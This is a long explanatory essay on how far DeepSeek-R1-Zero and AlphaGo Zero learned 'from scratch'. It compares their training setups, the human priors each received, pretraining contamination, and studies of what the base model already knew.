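# How much DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from scratch: a comparison with AlphaGo Zero

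## What "zero" meant in AlphaGo Zero and in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025. DeepSeek trained it to solve problems in mathematics, programming and logic by reinforcement learning. The model attempted each problem several times, a program checked the answers, and training made the successful attempts more likely. Developers usually train a model to imitate worked examples before this stage, but DeepSeek skipped that step. The name echoes AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that the London laboratory DeepMind presented in October 2017. AlphaGo Zero learned from games against itself, without studying any human games, and DeepMind described it as learning *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate.

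Before R1-Zero's reinforcement learning began, its base model had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words), most of them from text that people wrote. A comparison with AlphaGo Zero therefore has to establish how much of R1-Zero's reasoning came from trial and error and how much came from that text.

### The basic terms

Both systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Training changes the weights little by little. A trained network's abilities depend on the weights' starting values and on the signal used to adjust them.

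A language model usually goes through three stages of training. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues any text plausibly but has not been specifically trained to answer questions as an assistant would. R1-Zero's base model was DeepSeek-V3-Base. In the second stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate chosen example answers. In the third, reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the answers that receive a higher score, called the reward, more probable.

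Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy, the probability distribution from which a system draws its next step, which is a move in Go or a token in a language model. An outcome reward scores only the final result, such as a won game or a correct answer, and not the individual steps that led to it. In a reasoning model, those steps form the chain of thought, the text the model writes before its final answer.

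A human prior is any regularity that a system gets from human data or human design choices rather than from its own trial and error. Records of professional Go games supply human priors, and so does an engineer's decision to lay out a network's input as a square grid.

### What each system left out

Earlier versions of AlphaGo began by imitating people, training on thousands of games by human amateurs and professionals, according to DeepMind's announcement *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017). AlphaGo Zero skipped this step and started with completely random play. The technical paper, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017), describes a program with random initial weights, a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and a search procedure that looks ahead from each position. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games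 to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

A later match between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master tested the value of human data more directly. Master, which won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017, had the same network architecture, learning algorithm and search algorithm as Zero, but DeepMind had started its training on human games. A larger version of Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master by 89 games to 11. The match does not isolate the effect of the human games, because Master also used handcrafted input features and fast simulated playouts that Zero lacked. Still, the result gives no evidence that a Go program needs to start from human games to reach the highest level of play.

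DeepSeek dropped SFT for reasons similar to those that led DeepMind to drop human games. Silver and colleagues had argued that expert data can be expensive, unreliable or unavailable, and may limit what a system achieves. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) argues that a model which copies human reasoning cannot do better than its examples and will not explore routes that people do not take. DeepSeek therefore applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, a procedure since known as zero RL. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), scores each sampled answer against others to the same question. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and the required format. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for secondary-school students, the model's average accuracy rose during training from 15.6% to 77.9%.

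AlphaGo Zero and R1-Zero omitted different stages of training. Older AlphaGo programs first learned to predict the moves of human players, much as pretraining teaches a language model to predict the words of human writers. AlphaGo Zero skipped this predictive stage, while R1-Zero kept it and skipped supervised fine-tuning, a later stage of imitation that the AlphaGo programs never had. In this respect R1-Zero is most similar to AlphaGo Master, which also took its initial weights from human data and then improved by reinforcement learning. But Master learned from human games of Go, the game it was meant to win, while R1-Zero's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, learned from web pages and books on many subjects.

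Later writers have used "zero" in both senses, and the difference is easy to miss. *Absolute Zero* (2025), a paper on models that set their own training problems, defines the "zero setting" as reinforcement learning applied directly to a base language model. *The DeepSeek Series*, a technical overview on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, uses the more explicit term "zero-SFT". But the subtitle of *Absolute Zero* includes the phrase "zero data", and *Dr. Zero* (2026) likewise describes search agents "without training data". The phrase "pure reinforcement learning", which DeepSeek's paper uses and Scientific American repeated in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, can cause the same confusion. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of how R1 reasons, describes the training more exactly, as pretraining followed by reinforcement learning, with no other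 post-training.

### Did R1-Zero remove the human contribution?

DeepSeek's own paper makes a strong claim for R1-Zero, saying in an appendix on conventional training that the model explores reasoning patterns "independent of human priors".

By 29 January 2025, about a week after the release, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a benchmark of abstract puzzles named ARC-AGI, had made a similar claim in a headline. ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) argues that R1-Zero "removes the human bottleneck". Developers of reasoning models were thought to need human experts to label chains of thought, so the supply of experts would limit the subjects in which the models could improve. R1-Zero had no such labels but scored 14% on ARC-AGI-1, against 15.8% for R1, the sister model that DeepSeek trained with SFT, and 5% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this kind of reasoning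 training. ARC Prize concluded that SFT is unnecessary for accurate reasoning wherever a program can check the answers, and considered R1-Zero the prototype of a way of scaling with "zero human bottlenecks". It added that SFT still seemed necessary to extend reasoning to a wider range of subjects.

R1 and R1-Zero started from the same base model, so their similar scores show that SFT added little on these puzzles. The scores cannot show how much pretraining added, because both models had it.

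DeepSeek's researchers conclude that pretrained checkpoints (saved states of a network after pretraining) already have "substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks", and that hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power unlock it. They add in an appendix that the base model's training text had included many worked solutions, so it could generate plausible answers for reinforcement learning to select from. The starting score on AIME fits this account, since about one attempt in six was correct before any reward. *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, in Science News, similarly cautions that the base model may have guessed well because of the data DeepSeek had collected from the internet.

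The two statements in DeepSeek's paper are compatible only if "human priors" has a narrow meaning. According to the appendix passage, which is about SFT, human-written answers often leave out reflection and checking. R1-Zero was independent of those answers, but it still depended on human priors in the wider sense, which includes everything the base model had learned from text.

### A temporary bootstrap or a lasting aid

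Even if R1-Zero relied on human text, later systems may not have to. After R1 appeared, Jesse Hoogland, executive director of the research organisation Timaeus, argued on the forum LessWrong that human priors are a temporary bootstrapping mechanism, useful until methods exist that learn well from scratch. He described a recurring pattern in which researchers first train a system on human examples, then find a way to train one without them, and the second system performs better. His examples were AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero, agents for the video game Minecraft, and programs that prove theorems. The last item on his list was a language model pretrained on all human data, for which he left the next step open.

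Other participants questioned the examples. DreamerV3, the Minecraft agent, received a reward for each of twelve milestones on the way to a diamond and played a version of the game in which blocks were easier to break. AlphaProof, the theorem prover, used a pretrained language model and human-written problems, so one participant considered it more like AlphaGo than AlphaZero. Hoogland himself grouped current reasoning models with AlphaGo, as systems that begin with imitation and add reinforcement learning at the end.

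One reply argued instead that human priors help the search. Example reasoning gives a model patterns that reinforcement learning can exploit, and the space of possible solutions is so large that searching without them would probably be very hard. The same participant granted that R1-Zero hints that searching without them might be possible, and that perhaps nobody has yet spent enough computing power trying. Another pointed out that AlphaZero had advantages few domains offer, since its reward was very hard to cheat and it could generate as much fresh data as it needed.

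The disagreement stems from how hard it is to reach a first success. A Go game between two players making random moves still has a winner, so even the first game provides a training signal. By contrast, a random string of tokens almost never contains the solution to a mathematics problem.

DeepSeek's results bear on a smaller version of the dispute, whether human-style examples help a model that already has pretraining. For R1 the company collected thousands of "cold-start" examples, written in a conversational style of reasoning, and trained on them before reinforcement learning. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how research projects developed, quotes DeepSeek's researchers as reporting better performance than R1-Zero's from such data, "designed with human priors". The scores by stage in *DeepSeek-R1* are more mixed:

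- The first intermediate model with cold-start data followed instructions much better than R1-Zero (71.7 against 46.6 on the IF-Eval test) but fell to 59.0% on AIME, from R1-Zero's 77.9%. DeepSeek blames the small size of the cold-start set.
- The finished R1 reached 79.8% on AIME, barely above R1-Zero, and did worse on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8% against 88.1%).
- In programming contests R1 was far ahead, with a Codeforces rating of 2029 against 1444.

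R1 also had more training stages and more kinds of data than R1-Zero, so its gains did not come from the human-style examples alone. There is little evidence that the lack of these examples hurt R1-Zero's performance, at least in mathematics.

### Where human knowledge can enter

Tabula rasa is best treated as a matter of degree. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, September 2026) describes an experiment that comes about as close to the literal meaning as any with a sequence model. Two networks start from random weights. One writes short programs for a simple universal computer, and the other learns to predict the bytes they output. The first is rewarded when its programs teach the second something in line with what it has recently been learning. Neither trains on natural data, yet the predictor's error on human text, images and music falls in a regular way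 as computing power grows.

People made choices that mattered here too. Cowsik and colleagues used an existing network architecture, picked the reward after trying several at small scale, and tuned the training settings using the error on web text and DNA, which they acknowledge leaked information from that data into the training. They measured only prediction, which is very different from solving competition problems.

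Human knowledge can enter a system like AlphaGo Zero or R1-Zero at six points. The initial weights carry whatever the system learned in earlier training. The architecture can reflect what its designers know about the structure of the task. People have to supply the rules of the game or the problems to solve, and they have to decide what earns a reward. A prompt can include instructions on how to proceed. The last point is the medium of thought, which the system uses to work out its intermediate steps. AlphaGo Zero looks ahead through board positions, while R1-Zero writes in languages that people made.

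| Entry point | AlphaGo Zero | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | Random | DeepSeek-V3-Base, after pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens |
| Architecture | Convolutional network matched to the 19 × 19 board, with tree search | Language model with 671 billion parameters |
| Rules or problems | The rules of Go | Questions in mathematics, coding and logic |
| Reward | Win or loss | Correct answer and required format |
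| Prompt | None | Template that asks for reasoning, then an answer |
| Medium of thought | Board positions and move statistics | Text, chiefly English and Chinese |

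## How AlphaGo Zero learned Go from random play, and what it was given

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 × 19 points, and the player who controls the larger area at the end wins. AlphaGo Zero's only reward was the result of each game. A game can last hundreds of moves, and the result alone does not show which of them were good. DeepMind therefore put a search procedure inside the training loop, which gave the network a separate target for every move.

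### The training loop

The network takes the current position and recent board history as input and produces two outputs. The first, *p*, is a list of 362 move probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The second, *v*, is a number between −1 and +1 that estimates how the game will end for the player whose turn it is. The network's weights start out random, so both outputs are meaningless at first.

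Before each move, the program improves on the network's first guess with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores a growing tree of possible continuations. Silver and colleagues used 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation has three steps:

1. The search follows the tree down from the current position. At every position it takes the move with the highest value of *Q* + *U*. *Q* is the average of the evaluations found so far beyond that move. *U* is a bonus proportional to *P* × √(visits to all moves from that position) / (1 + *N*), where *P* is the network's probability for the move and *N* is the number of earlier simulations that took it.
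2. When the search reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds the position, and the network evaluates it once.
3. The search carries the resulting *v* back along the path, adding one to each move's visit count and updating its *Q*.

The bonus directs early simulations towards moves the network rates highly. It shrinks as a move gets more visits, so later simulations concentrate on moves that have turned out well. After the simulations, the program converts the visit counts into a new set of move probabilities, π, which usually favour much stronger moves than *p* does.

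The program picks moves for both sides from π. A game ends when both players pass, when one side resigns because its position looks hopeless, or after 722 moves. DeepMind also added random noise at the start of each search so that any legal move might be tried.

The result, *z*, is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser, so even the first random games carry a signal. The program stores each position together with its π and *z*, and training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce this loss:

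*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σₐ πₐ log *p*ₐ + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the win estimate. If the network estimated 0.2 and the player lost, the term is (−1 − 0.2)², or 1.44.

The second term, the cross-entropy, is a sum over all moves *a* that measures how far the network's probabilities are from the search's. If the search gives one move 80% and another 20%, while the network gives each 50%, the term is about 0.69. It falls to its minimum of about 0.50 when the network also gives 80% and 20%.

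The third term discourages large weights, which helps to prevent the network from memorising its training games. DeepMind set *c* to 0.0001.

The result of the game enters this formula only through the first term. The move probabilities are trained to match the search results, and the search relies on the win estimates, so improving either output leads to better targets for the next round. To avoid getting worse, DeepMind used a new version of the network to generate training games only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games against the best version so far.

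Silver and colleagues mention two earlier Go programs, NeuroGo and RLGO, that also learned from games against themselves. Both reached only a weak amateur level, even though NeuroGo's network was designed around Go concepts such as territory and connected stones.

### The two training runs

The first run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol and taken several months to train. After 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0, with two hours of thinking time per player, as in Lee Sedol's match in Seoul. AlphaGo Zero ran on a single machine with four of Google's specialised processors (TPUs), while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

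For the second run, DeepMind doubled the network's main building blocks from 20 to 40, trained for about 40 days and generated 29 million games. The program reached an Elo rating of 5,185, against 4,858 for AlphaGo Master and 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee. On this scale, a lead of 200 points corresponds to a 75% chance of winning.

The same network had a rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search. That is well below AlphaGo Lee's rating, so a large part of AlphaGo Zero's playing strength came from search during the game, in addition to what search had contributed in training.

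### What DeepMind supplied

Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of Go that the program used:

- **The rules.** The search applied the exact rules to work out the position after each imagined move and to score finished games. The program also received the set of legal moves in every position.
- **A scoring method.** DeepMind used Tromp-Taylor scoring in training, because the scoring rules that people normally use are not well defined when a game stops before the borders are settled.
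- **The shape of the board.** The input was a 19 × 19 image, and the network was convolutional, meaning that it applied the same small pattern detectors at every point.
- **Symmetries.** A Go position keeps its value when the board is rotated or reflected. DeepMind added rotated and reflected copies to the training data and also used them during search. The input always showed the board from the point of view of the player to move.

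The designers also made choices that are not specific to Go. They took the network design from image recognition and tuned the search settings automatically, using a network from a preliminary run. In a comparison of four networks trained on the same self-play games, a residual design, which has shortcut connections between layers, added more than 600 Elo points compared with the older design. Combining the two outputs in a single network added about 600 more.

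The program had no handcrafted rules for choosing or excluding moves. It could even fill in its own "eyes", the enclosed spaces that keep a group of stones alive. All previous programs had excluded that move.

### Was it a blank slate?

The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, argued that DeepMind had overstated its claim to have started tabula rasa. He described cognition as a function of innate algorithms, innate ways of representing information, innate knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have no innate representations or knowledge and almost no innate algorithms, perhaps just a rule for adjusting weights after a reward. AlphaGo Zero had tree search, convolution, the rules of Go and the board's symmetries before its first game. Its programmers, several of whom knew Go very well, chose all of these. Fan Hui, a co-author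 of the AlphaGo Zero paper, had been European champion.

Marcus mainly compared AlphaGo Zero with DeepMind's earlier program for Atari video games, which was closer to a blank slate. The Atari program received the screen pixels, the score and the possible joystick moves, but no rules, game-specific data augmentation or tree search. Marcus thought it unlikely that this program could have mastered Go, and inferred that AlphaGo Zero owed part of its strength to the extra structure. He also suspected that DeepMind had tried the program on Go and not reported the failure, but he offered no evidence.

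Marcus's description is accurate, and most of it matches DeepMind's own list. The disagreement is mainly about what counts as knowledge. Silver and colleagues claimed that the program had no domain knowledge beyond the basic rules, and tree search is a general method that works for many games. Marcus counted any structure that learning did not produce. By his standard, AlphaGo Zero was clearly not a blank slate, and the phrase "without human knowledge" in the title of DeepMind's paper was an overstatement. But nothing on either list contains a human judgement about which Go moves are good. The program had to learn that for itself, which is the main difference from a language model whose training text includes worked solutions.

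A later DeepMind system, MuZero, removed one of the items that Marcus had listed. AlphaGo Zero's search needs the rules to calculate what the board will look like after an imagined move. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced that calculation with a learned one. MuZero has three parts:

- The first turns the observed board into a hidden state, which is a set of numbers with no fixed meaning.
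- The second takes a hidden state and an imagined move, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
- The third produces move probabilities and a value from a hidden state, as AlphaGo Zero's network does from a real position.

Training runs the model five imagined moves ahead and compares its predictions with the search probabilities, results and rewards from actual play. The hidden state only has to support good predictions and doesn't need to resemble a Go board.

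MuZero matched AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, in chess and shogi and was slightly stronger in Go, although its network had 16 blocks and AlphaZero's had 20. Even when searching for up to 10 seconds per move, compared with about 0.1 seconds in training, MuZero played Go as well with its learned model as a program that searched with the exact rules.

The same algorithm, MuZero, set a new record for average performance on 57 Atari games. This answers another of Marcus's points, that a system for both board games and video games would need more built-in machinery than a system for either alone. MuZero needed an extra component, the learned model, but it no longer needed the rules in its search.

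MuZero kept most of Marcus's other items, including tree search and the same type of convolutional network as AlphaZero. The environment also still applied the rules in the real games MuZero learned from, returning the new position after each move and the win, draw or loss at the end. MuZero shows that a program can learn the rules well enough to plan with them, but not that it can do without search. When Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's training method with one that used no search, on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, the program learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

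### Which ingredients matter

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) describes KataGo, an open-source Go program that started from random play without any human games, but with some human knowledge put back. Its network received extra inputs marking how many free points each group of stones has next to it, which areas are permanently safe, and which stones the opponent can capture in a "ladder", a zigzag chase that may cross the whole board. Wu also added two small shortcuts for ending games sooner.

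To measure the effect, Wu trained a version without these inputs and shortcuts. After the same amount of computation, about two days' worth, it had an Elo rating of 1,168, against 1,329 for the full program. (These ratings are not comparable with DeepMind's.) It needed about 1.55 times as much training to reach the same strength. The program still improved without this human knowledge, but the runs were too short to show whether the gap would eventually close.

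A more informative training signal helped slightly more. KataGo's network also learned to predict the final score and which player would own each point at the end of the game. The ownership of each point shows which part of the board the network misjudged, which the game's result alone does not show. Removing these predictions reduced the rating to 1,139, and training to the same strength took 1.65 times as long. With its full set of improvements, most of them not specific to Go, KataGo needed about one-fiftieth of the computation used to train ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero.

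KataGo also trained on different board sizes and rules, and a single network learned to handle them all. Marcus had pointed out that AlphaGo Zero was tied to one board size. KataGo's results suggest that this limit came from how DeepMind set up the training, not from self-play itself.

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, tested the most important item on Marcus's list, tree search, by training QZero without any search. QZero's network gives each possible move a value, *Q*, which estimates the final result if the player makes that move. Because one player's gain is the other's loss, the training target for a move is any immediate reward minus the value of the position the opponent then faces. Correct values at the end of the game gradually spread back to earlier moves.

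The first three attempts at this failed. The early targets came from a random network, and the outputs collapsed to identical values and never recovered. Liu and Wang then added a first phase in which the network learned directly from the final results of whole games, and the next three attempts all succeeded.

After five months of training on seven graphics processors, QZero reached the rank of 5 dan on an online platform, which Liu and Wang put at an Elo rating of 2,000 to 2,100. They call this comparable to AlphaGo, based on the rating of about 2,200 that the original AlphaGo's network reached without search. AlphaGo Zero's network, which had learned from search, reached 3,055, also playing without search. Top professionals are rated about 3,600 to 3,800.

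QZero therefore shows that a program can learn to play Go at a strong amateur level without search. Whether QZero could reach the level of AlphaGo Zero is unknown. It had far less computing power and a smaller network than the 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero, and it was still improving when Liu and Wang tested it, so the difference in strength cannot be attributed to search alone.

Like AlphaGo Zero, QZero also used the board's symmetries, a mask that blocked illegal moves, and almost the same convolutional network. Its reward gave more information than a plain win or loss because it grew with the winning margin. During the first two months, the researchers frequently adjusted the training settings by hand.

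| | AlphaGo Zero | MuZero | KataGo | QZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | None | None | None | None |
| Search during training | Yes, with exact rules | Yes, with a learned model | Yes, with exact rules | No |
| Network | Convolutional | Convolutional | Convolutional | Convolutional |
| Signal from the game's result | Win or loss | Win, draw or loss | Win or loss, score, owner of each point | Win or loss, winning margin |

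All four programs reached at least a strong amateur level without human games, but each had a convolutional network and an environment that enforced the rules and reported the correct result. The experiments leave open whether a program could reach that level without a convolutional network, but none of these methods could replace a reliable game result.

### Human patterns without human games

Although AlphaGo Zero was not trained on human games, much of what it learned was familiar to Go players. Silver and colleagues report that 3 hours into the three-day run, it concentrated on capturing stones, as human beginners do. By 19 hours its games showed the basics of keeping groups alive, building influence and surrounding territory. By 70 hours it was playing balanced games with several battles going on at once.

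AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered joseki, the standard corner sequences that professionals have worked out over generations. Silver and colleagues show five common joseki that appeared during training. At 47 hours, the corner sequence it played most often was also common among professionals, but it later came to prefer a previously unknown variation.

AlphaGo Zero learned some parts of Go in a different order from people. Ladders are among the first things people learn, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training. KataGo's network received information about ladders as a ready-made input.

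AlphaGo Zero had no human games to copy. Through trial and error, it found sequences that human players also use, because they work well under the rules of Go. A resemblance to human behaviour therefore does not by itself prove that a system copied it from people. A system that has trained on human text may have copied the behaviour or found it through trial and error.

DeepMind also compared self-play with imitation. It trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves in a large collection of amateur games from KGS, an online Go server. It then tested both networks on professional games that neither had trained on. The human-trained network predicted the professional's move 54.3% of the time. The self-play network predicted 49.0% of moves after three days of training, and a larger self-play network predicted 51.3% after 40 days.

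Yet the self-play program played better, and it overtook the human-trained one within the first 24 hours of training. A network trained to predict human moves learns people's mistakes too, because its goal is to match them rather than to win. The comparison may make imitation look weaker than it is, because the human games it trained on were played by amateurs. AlphaGo Master, which combined imitation with self-play, came much closer to AlphaGo Zero's strength.

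Silver and colleagues write in their main text that the human-trained network better predicted who would win professional games, but their data table shows it with a larger error than the three-day self-play network, 0.207 against 0.177. If the table is right, the self-play network judged positions better even in games between people.

The self-play network had never seen a human game, yet it gave its highest probability to the professional's move in 49% of positions, each with up to 362 options.

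### Reading a system that writes nothing

The search in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero leaves a record of positions, visit counts and values. This record shows which moves the program favored, but not why. To find out what the programs' neural networks have learned, researchers have to examine their activations, the numbers their layers produce as they process a position.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's neural network. Earlier work had found human concepts in networks trained on human data, but the concepts might have come from that data. AlphaZero had learned by self-play alone, so it was a better test of whether a network could develop such concepts without human examples. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, co-wrote the paper.

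Chess was a convenient choice because chess programs already contain formulas for many human concepts. Some are simple, such as whether a player has a passed pawn, which no enemy pawn can stop on its way to the far side of the board. Others are broader, such as how freely the pieces can move or how good the position is overall. For each concept, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates the concept's value from a weighted sum of the network's activations. They kept the probes sparse, so each used only a few activations. They repeated this for every block of the network and for many stages of training, which showed when and where each concept appeared.

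McGrath and colleagues also trained probes on the network's raw input, since a probe might succeed merely because the concept is easy to read off the board. For many concepts, the probes on the activations were more accurate, which indicates that the network had computed something related to the concept. Many of the concepts appeared at about the same time early in training, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was also changing rapidly. A second training run followed a very similar course.

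The researchers also tried to predict AlphaZero's win estimate from sets of human concepts. Early in training, the estimate depended mainly on material, the total value of each side's pieces. King safety and piece mobility became important only later. AlphaZero's opening preferences changed during training in a different way from those of top human players over the history of chess.

Probing can show that a concept correlates with the network's activations, but not that the network uses the concept to choose its moves. It is also limited to concepts that people have already defined. The probes did not reproduce these human concepts completely, so AlphaZero's version of a concept such as king safety may differ from a chess player's.

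*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) looked for chess ideas in AlphaZero that people did not yet have. The researchers used AlphaZero's training history to select complex positions, then searched its activations for directions that corresponded to a plan of play. They kept a candidate only if it could be taught to another AI agent, which showed that it contained useful information, and if it was new, which they judged by comparing AlphaZero's games with human ones.

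There were no words for these concepts, so the researchers turned each one into a set of chess puzzles. They then tested whether four of the world's top grandmasters could understand and apply the concepts after studying examples, along with parts of AlphaZero's search as an explanation.

The method covers only part of what AlphaZero learned. It looks for concepts that a sparse linear formula can capture, and it explains each plan by a single concept, though a strong move may serve several purposes. It also requires rare expertise. Even with the search record available, learning a few ideas from AlphaZero took purpose-built puzzles and some of the best chess players in the world.

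## What the base model had learned from text before any reward

R1-Zero's first answers came from DeepSeek-V3-Base, so how much R1-Zero gained from reinforcement learning depends on what this base model could already do. The base model sometimes stopped to reconsider an answer, a behavior that DeepSeek presented as a product of reinforcement learning.

### The training text

The base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens from ordinary web pages and e-books, mostly in Chinese and English. DeepSeek says it included no synthetic data, meaning text that a model generates for use in training. It describes the training text in an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* and again in the supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

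DeepSeek noticed that some web pages in the base model's training data contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that the base model may have picked up knowledge from those models indirectly. It says it did not deliberately add such answers during the "cooldown", the final phase of pretraining, which also used only web text.

The base model's training text contained a lot of mathematics and computer code. DeepSeek takes this as a sign that the model had seen a large volume of "reasoning trace data", text that works through a problem step by step. DeepSeek gives no figures for the reasoning traces or the OpenAI answers, so outsiders cannot tell what share of the text each accounted for.

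Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) both train a network to predict the next token. They differ mainly in the text, which developers choose carefully for SFT. A forum page with an algebra question and a full solution therefore teaches a base model in much the same way as an SFT example would. Although R1-Zero skipped SFT, its base model had already learned from worked solutions in its pretraining text.

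R1-Zero's base model also learned human reasoning indirectly, from answers written by OpenAI's models. OpenAI had trained its chat models on human demonstrations and ratings, which shaped how they explain solutions. By learning to predict their answers, the base model learned some of that style.

The OpenAI answers probably included little of the long, self-correcting reasoning that R1-Zero later produced. DeepSeek gives July 2024 as the base model's knowledge cutoff, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. OpenAI also did not show users o1's full chain of thought.

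### Test questions in the training text

Training data from the web may also include the questions later used to test a model. This is called contamination, and it means a high score could reflect memory instead of reasoning. To reduce it, DeepSeek removed any text that shared a 10-gram, a run of ten consecutive words or tokens, with a test question or its reference solution. In mathematics alone, this removed about six million texts. DeepSeek applied the same filter to the mathematics problems for reinforcement learning, which it took only from competitions held before 2023.

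The filter catches copies but can miss paraphrases. Suppose a test contains the question "Find the sum of all positive integers n such that n + 3 divides 50". The filter would match a page that repeats this sentence, but not one that words the same problem as "Which whole numbers n above zero make 50 a multiple of n + 3? Add them up". DeepSeek acknowledges this limit and says that benchmarks released before 2024 may be contaminated.

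The 2024 AIME took place early that year, so its problems were online several months before the base model's training cutoff. But R1-Zero scored 88.1% on a Chinese olympiad held after the cutoff, so memorised test questions are unlikely to explain most of its ability.

The filter makes the test scores more trustworthy but does not bring the base model much closer to a blank slate, because the training text still contained solved problems on the same topics. Those problems are the main source of what the model had learned about mathematics from people.

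### How the base model behaved

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran DeepSeek-V3-Base themselves, and their paper, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, provides the most direct evidence about it. Earlier researchers had suggested that the models used in attempts to reproduce R1-Zero already reflected on their answers before reinforcement learning, but they had not tested the base model that DeepSeek used.

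"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training" tested six base models on 500 questions from MATH, a set of secondary-school competition problems. The models were DeepSeek-V3-Base, the much smaller DeepSeek-Math-7B, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and three from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The paper examined whether the models tried to answer, how often they could answer correctly, and whether they reconsidered their work.

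A base model may follow an exercise with another exercise instead of a solution. Liu and colleagues tried presenting questions alone, in a template made for Qwen's mathematics models, and in the template from R1-Zero's training. The Qwen template includes instructions to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. The R1-Zero template introduces a conversation with an assistant that thinks before it answers. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether each response attempted an answer.

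Given only the question, DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often of the six models, so Liu and colleagues called it a "nearly pure base model". It answered more often with the R1 template, probably because the template sets up a conversation in which an answer would naturally come next. The low rate without the template partly supports DeepSeek's account, because the model did not behave like an assistant by default, whatever it had learned from chatbot answers on the web.

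The researchers also measured pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight sampled answers is correct. All six models solved enough problems that reinforcement learning would have correct answers to reward. The Qwen2.5 models scored highest, ahead of DeepSeek-V3-Base.

DeepSeek's own measurements also show considerable ability at the start. Early in R1-Zero's training, its accuracy on the MATH benchmark was about 78% on level 4 problems and 55% on level 5, the hardest level. Reinforcement learning later raised these to 95% and 90%.

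Some of this early success may come from memory. MATH has been public since 2021, so it is among the benchmarks that DeepSeek says may be contaminated. Liu and colleagues took their questions from its training set, which developers have less reason to filter out than the test set.

To count responses that showed self-reflection, Liu and colleagues searched for phrases such as "recheck", "think again" and "double-check", and also asked GPT-4o-mini to judge each response. They counted a response only if both methods found self-reflection, because each method made mistakes. For example, the phrase search flagged a solution that said to increase a number "and check again", which was just the next step of the method.

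DeepSeek-V3-Base produced a fair number of self-reflective responses. In one, it wrote "Aha!" on finding that it could use a trigonometric identity. In another, about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." The stage direction between asterisks looks like something from an online chat. A third response included a suggestion to check for an error and verify the conditions of the problem.

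The models also differed in their wording. Llama often used "think again". The Qwen2.5 models used "re-evaluate", "re-examine" and "verify again", which never appeared in the DeepSeek models' responses. Liu and colleagues suspect these differences come from the pretraining data.

DeepSeek-V3-Base wrote "Aha" and "wait" before R1-Zero's reinforcement learning began, so it must have learned these expressions from text, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned its joseki by trial and error.

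### Why Qwen2.5 is a poor substitute

Most public attempts to reproduce R1-Zero started from Qwen2.5 models, which are much smaller than DeepSeek-V3-Base and easier to train. Unlike DeepSeek-V3-Base, the Qwen2.5 models that Liu and colleagues tested always attempted an answer when given only the question. The pretraining data for the mathematics versions included question-and-answer pairs from chat models. Liu and colleagues suspect that the models were trained on each question and answer as one continuous text, which would make them similar to models that have had supervised fine-tuning.

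The researchers then tested two of the mathematics models on five benchmarks, and their average scores depended heavily on the prompt:

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Four worked examples before the question | 19.7% | 23.8% |
| R1 template | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen template | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| Question only | 33.1% | 38.2% |

The choice of prompt can make reinforcement learning look more powerful than it is. When Liu and colleagues trained the smaller model on a suitable set of questions, it reached about 40% with any of the templates. That was about 32 percentage points above its score with the R1 template before training, but only about 7 points above its score with the bare question. Most of the apparent improvement with the R1 template came from recovering an ability that the unfamiliar prompt had disrupted.

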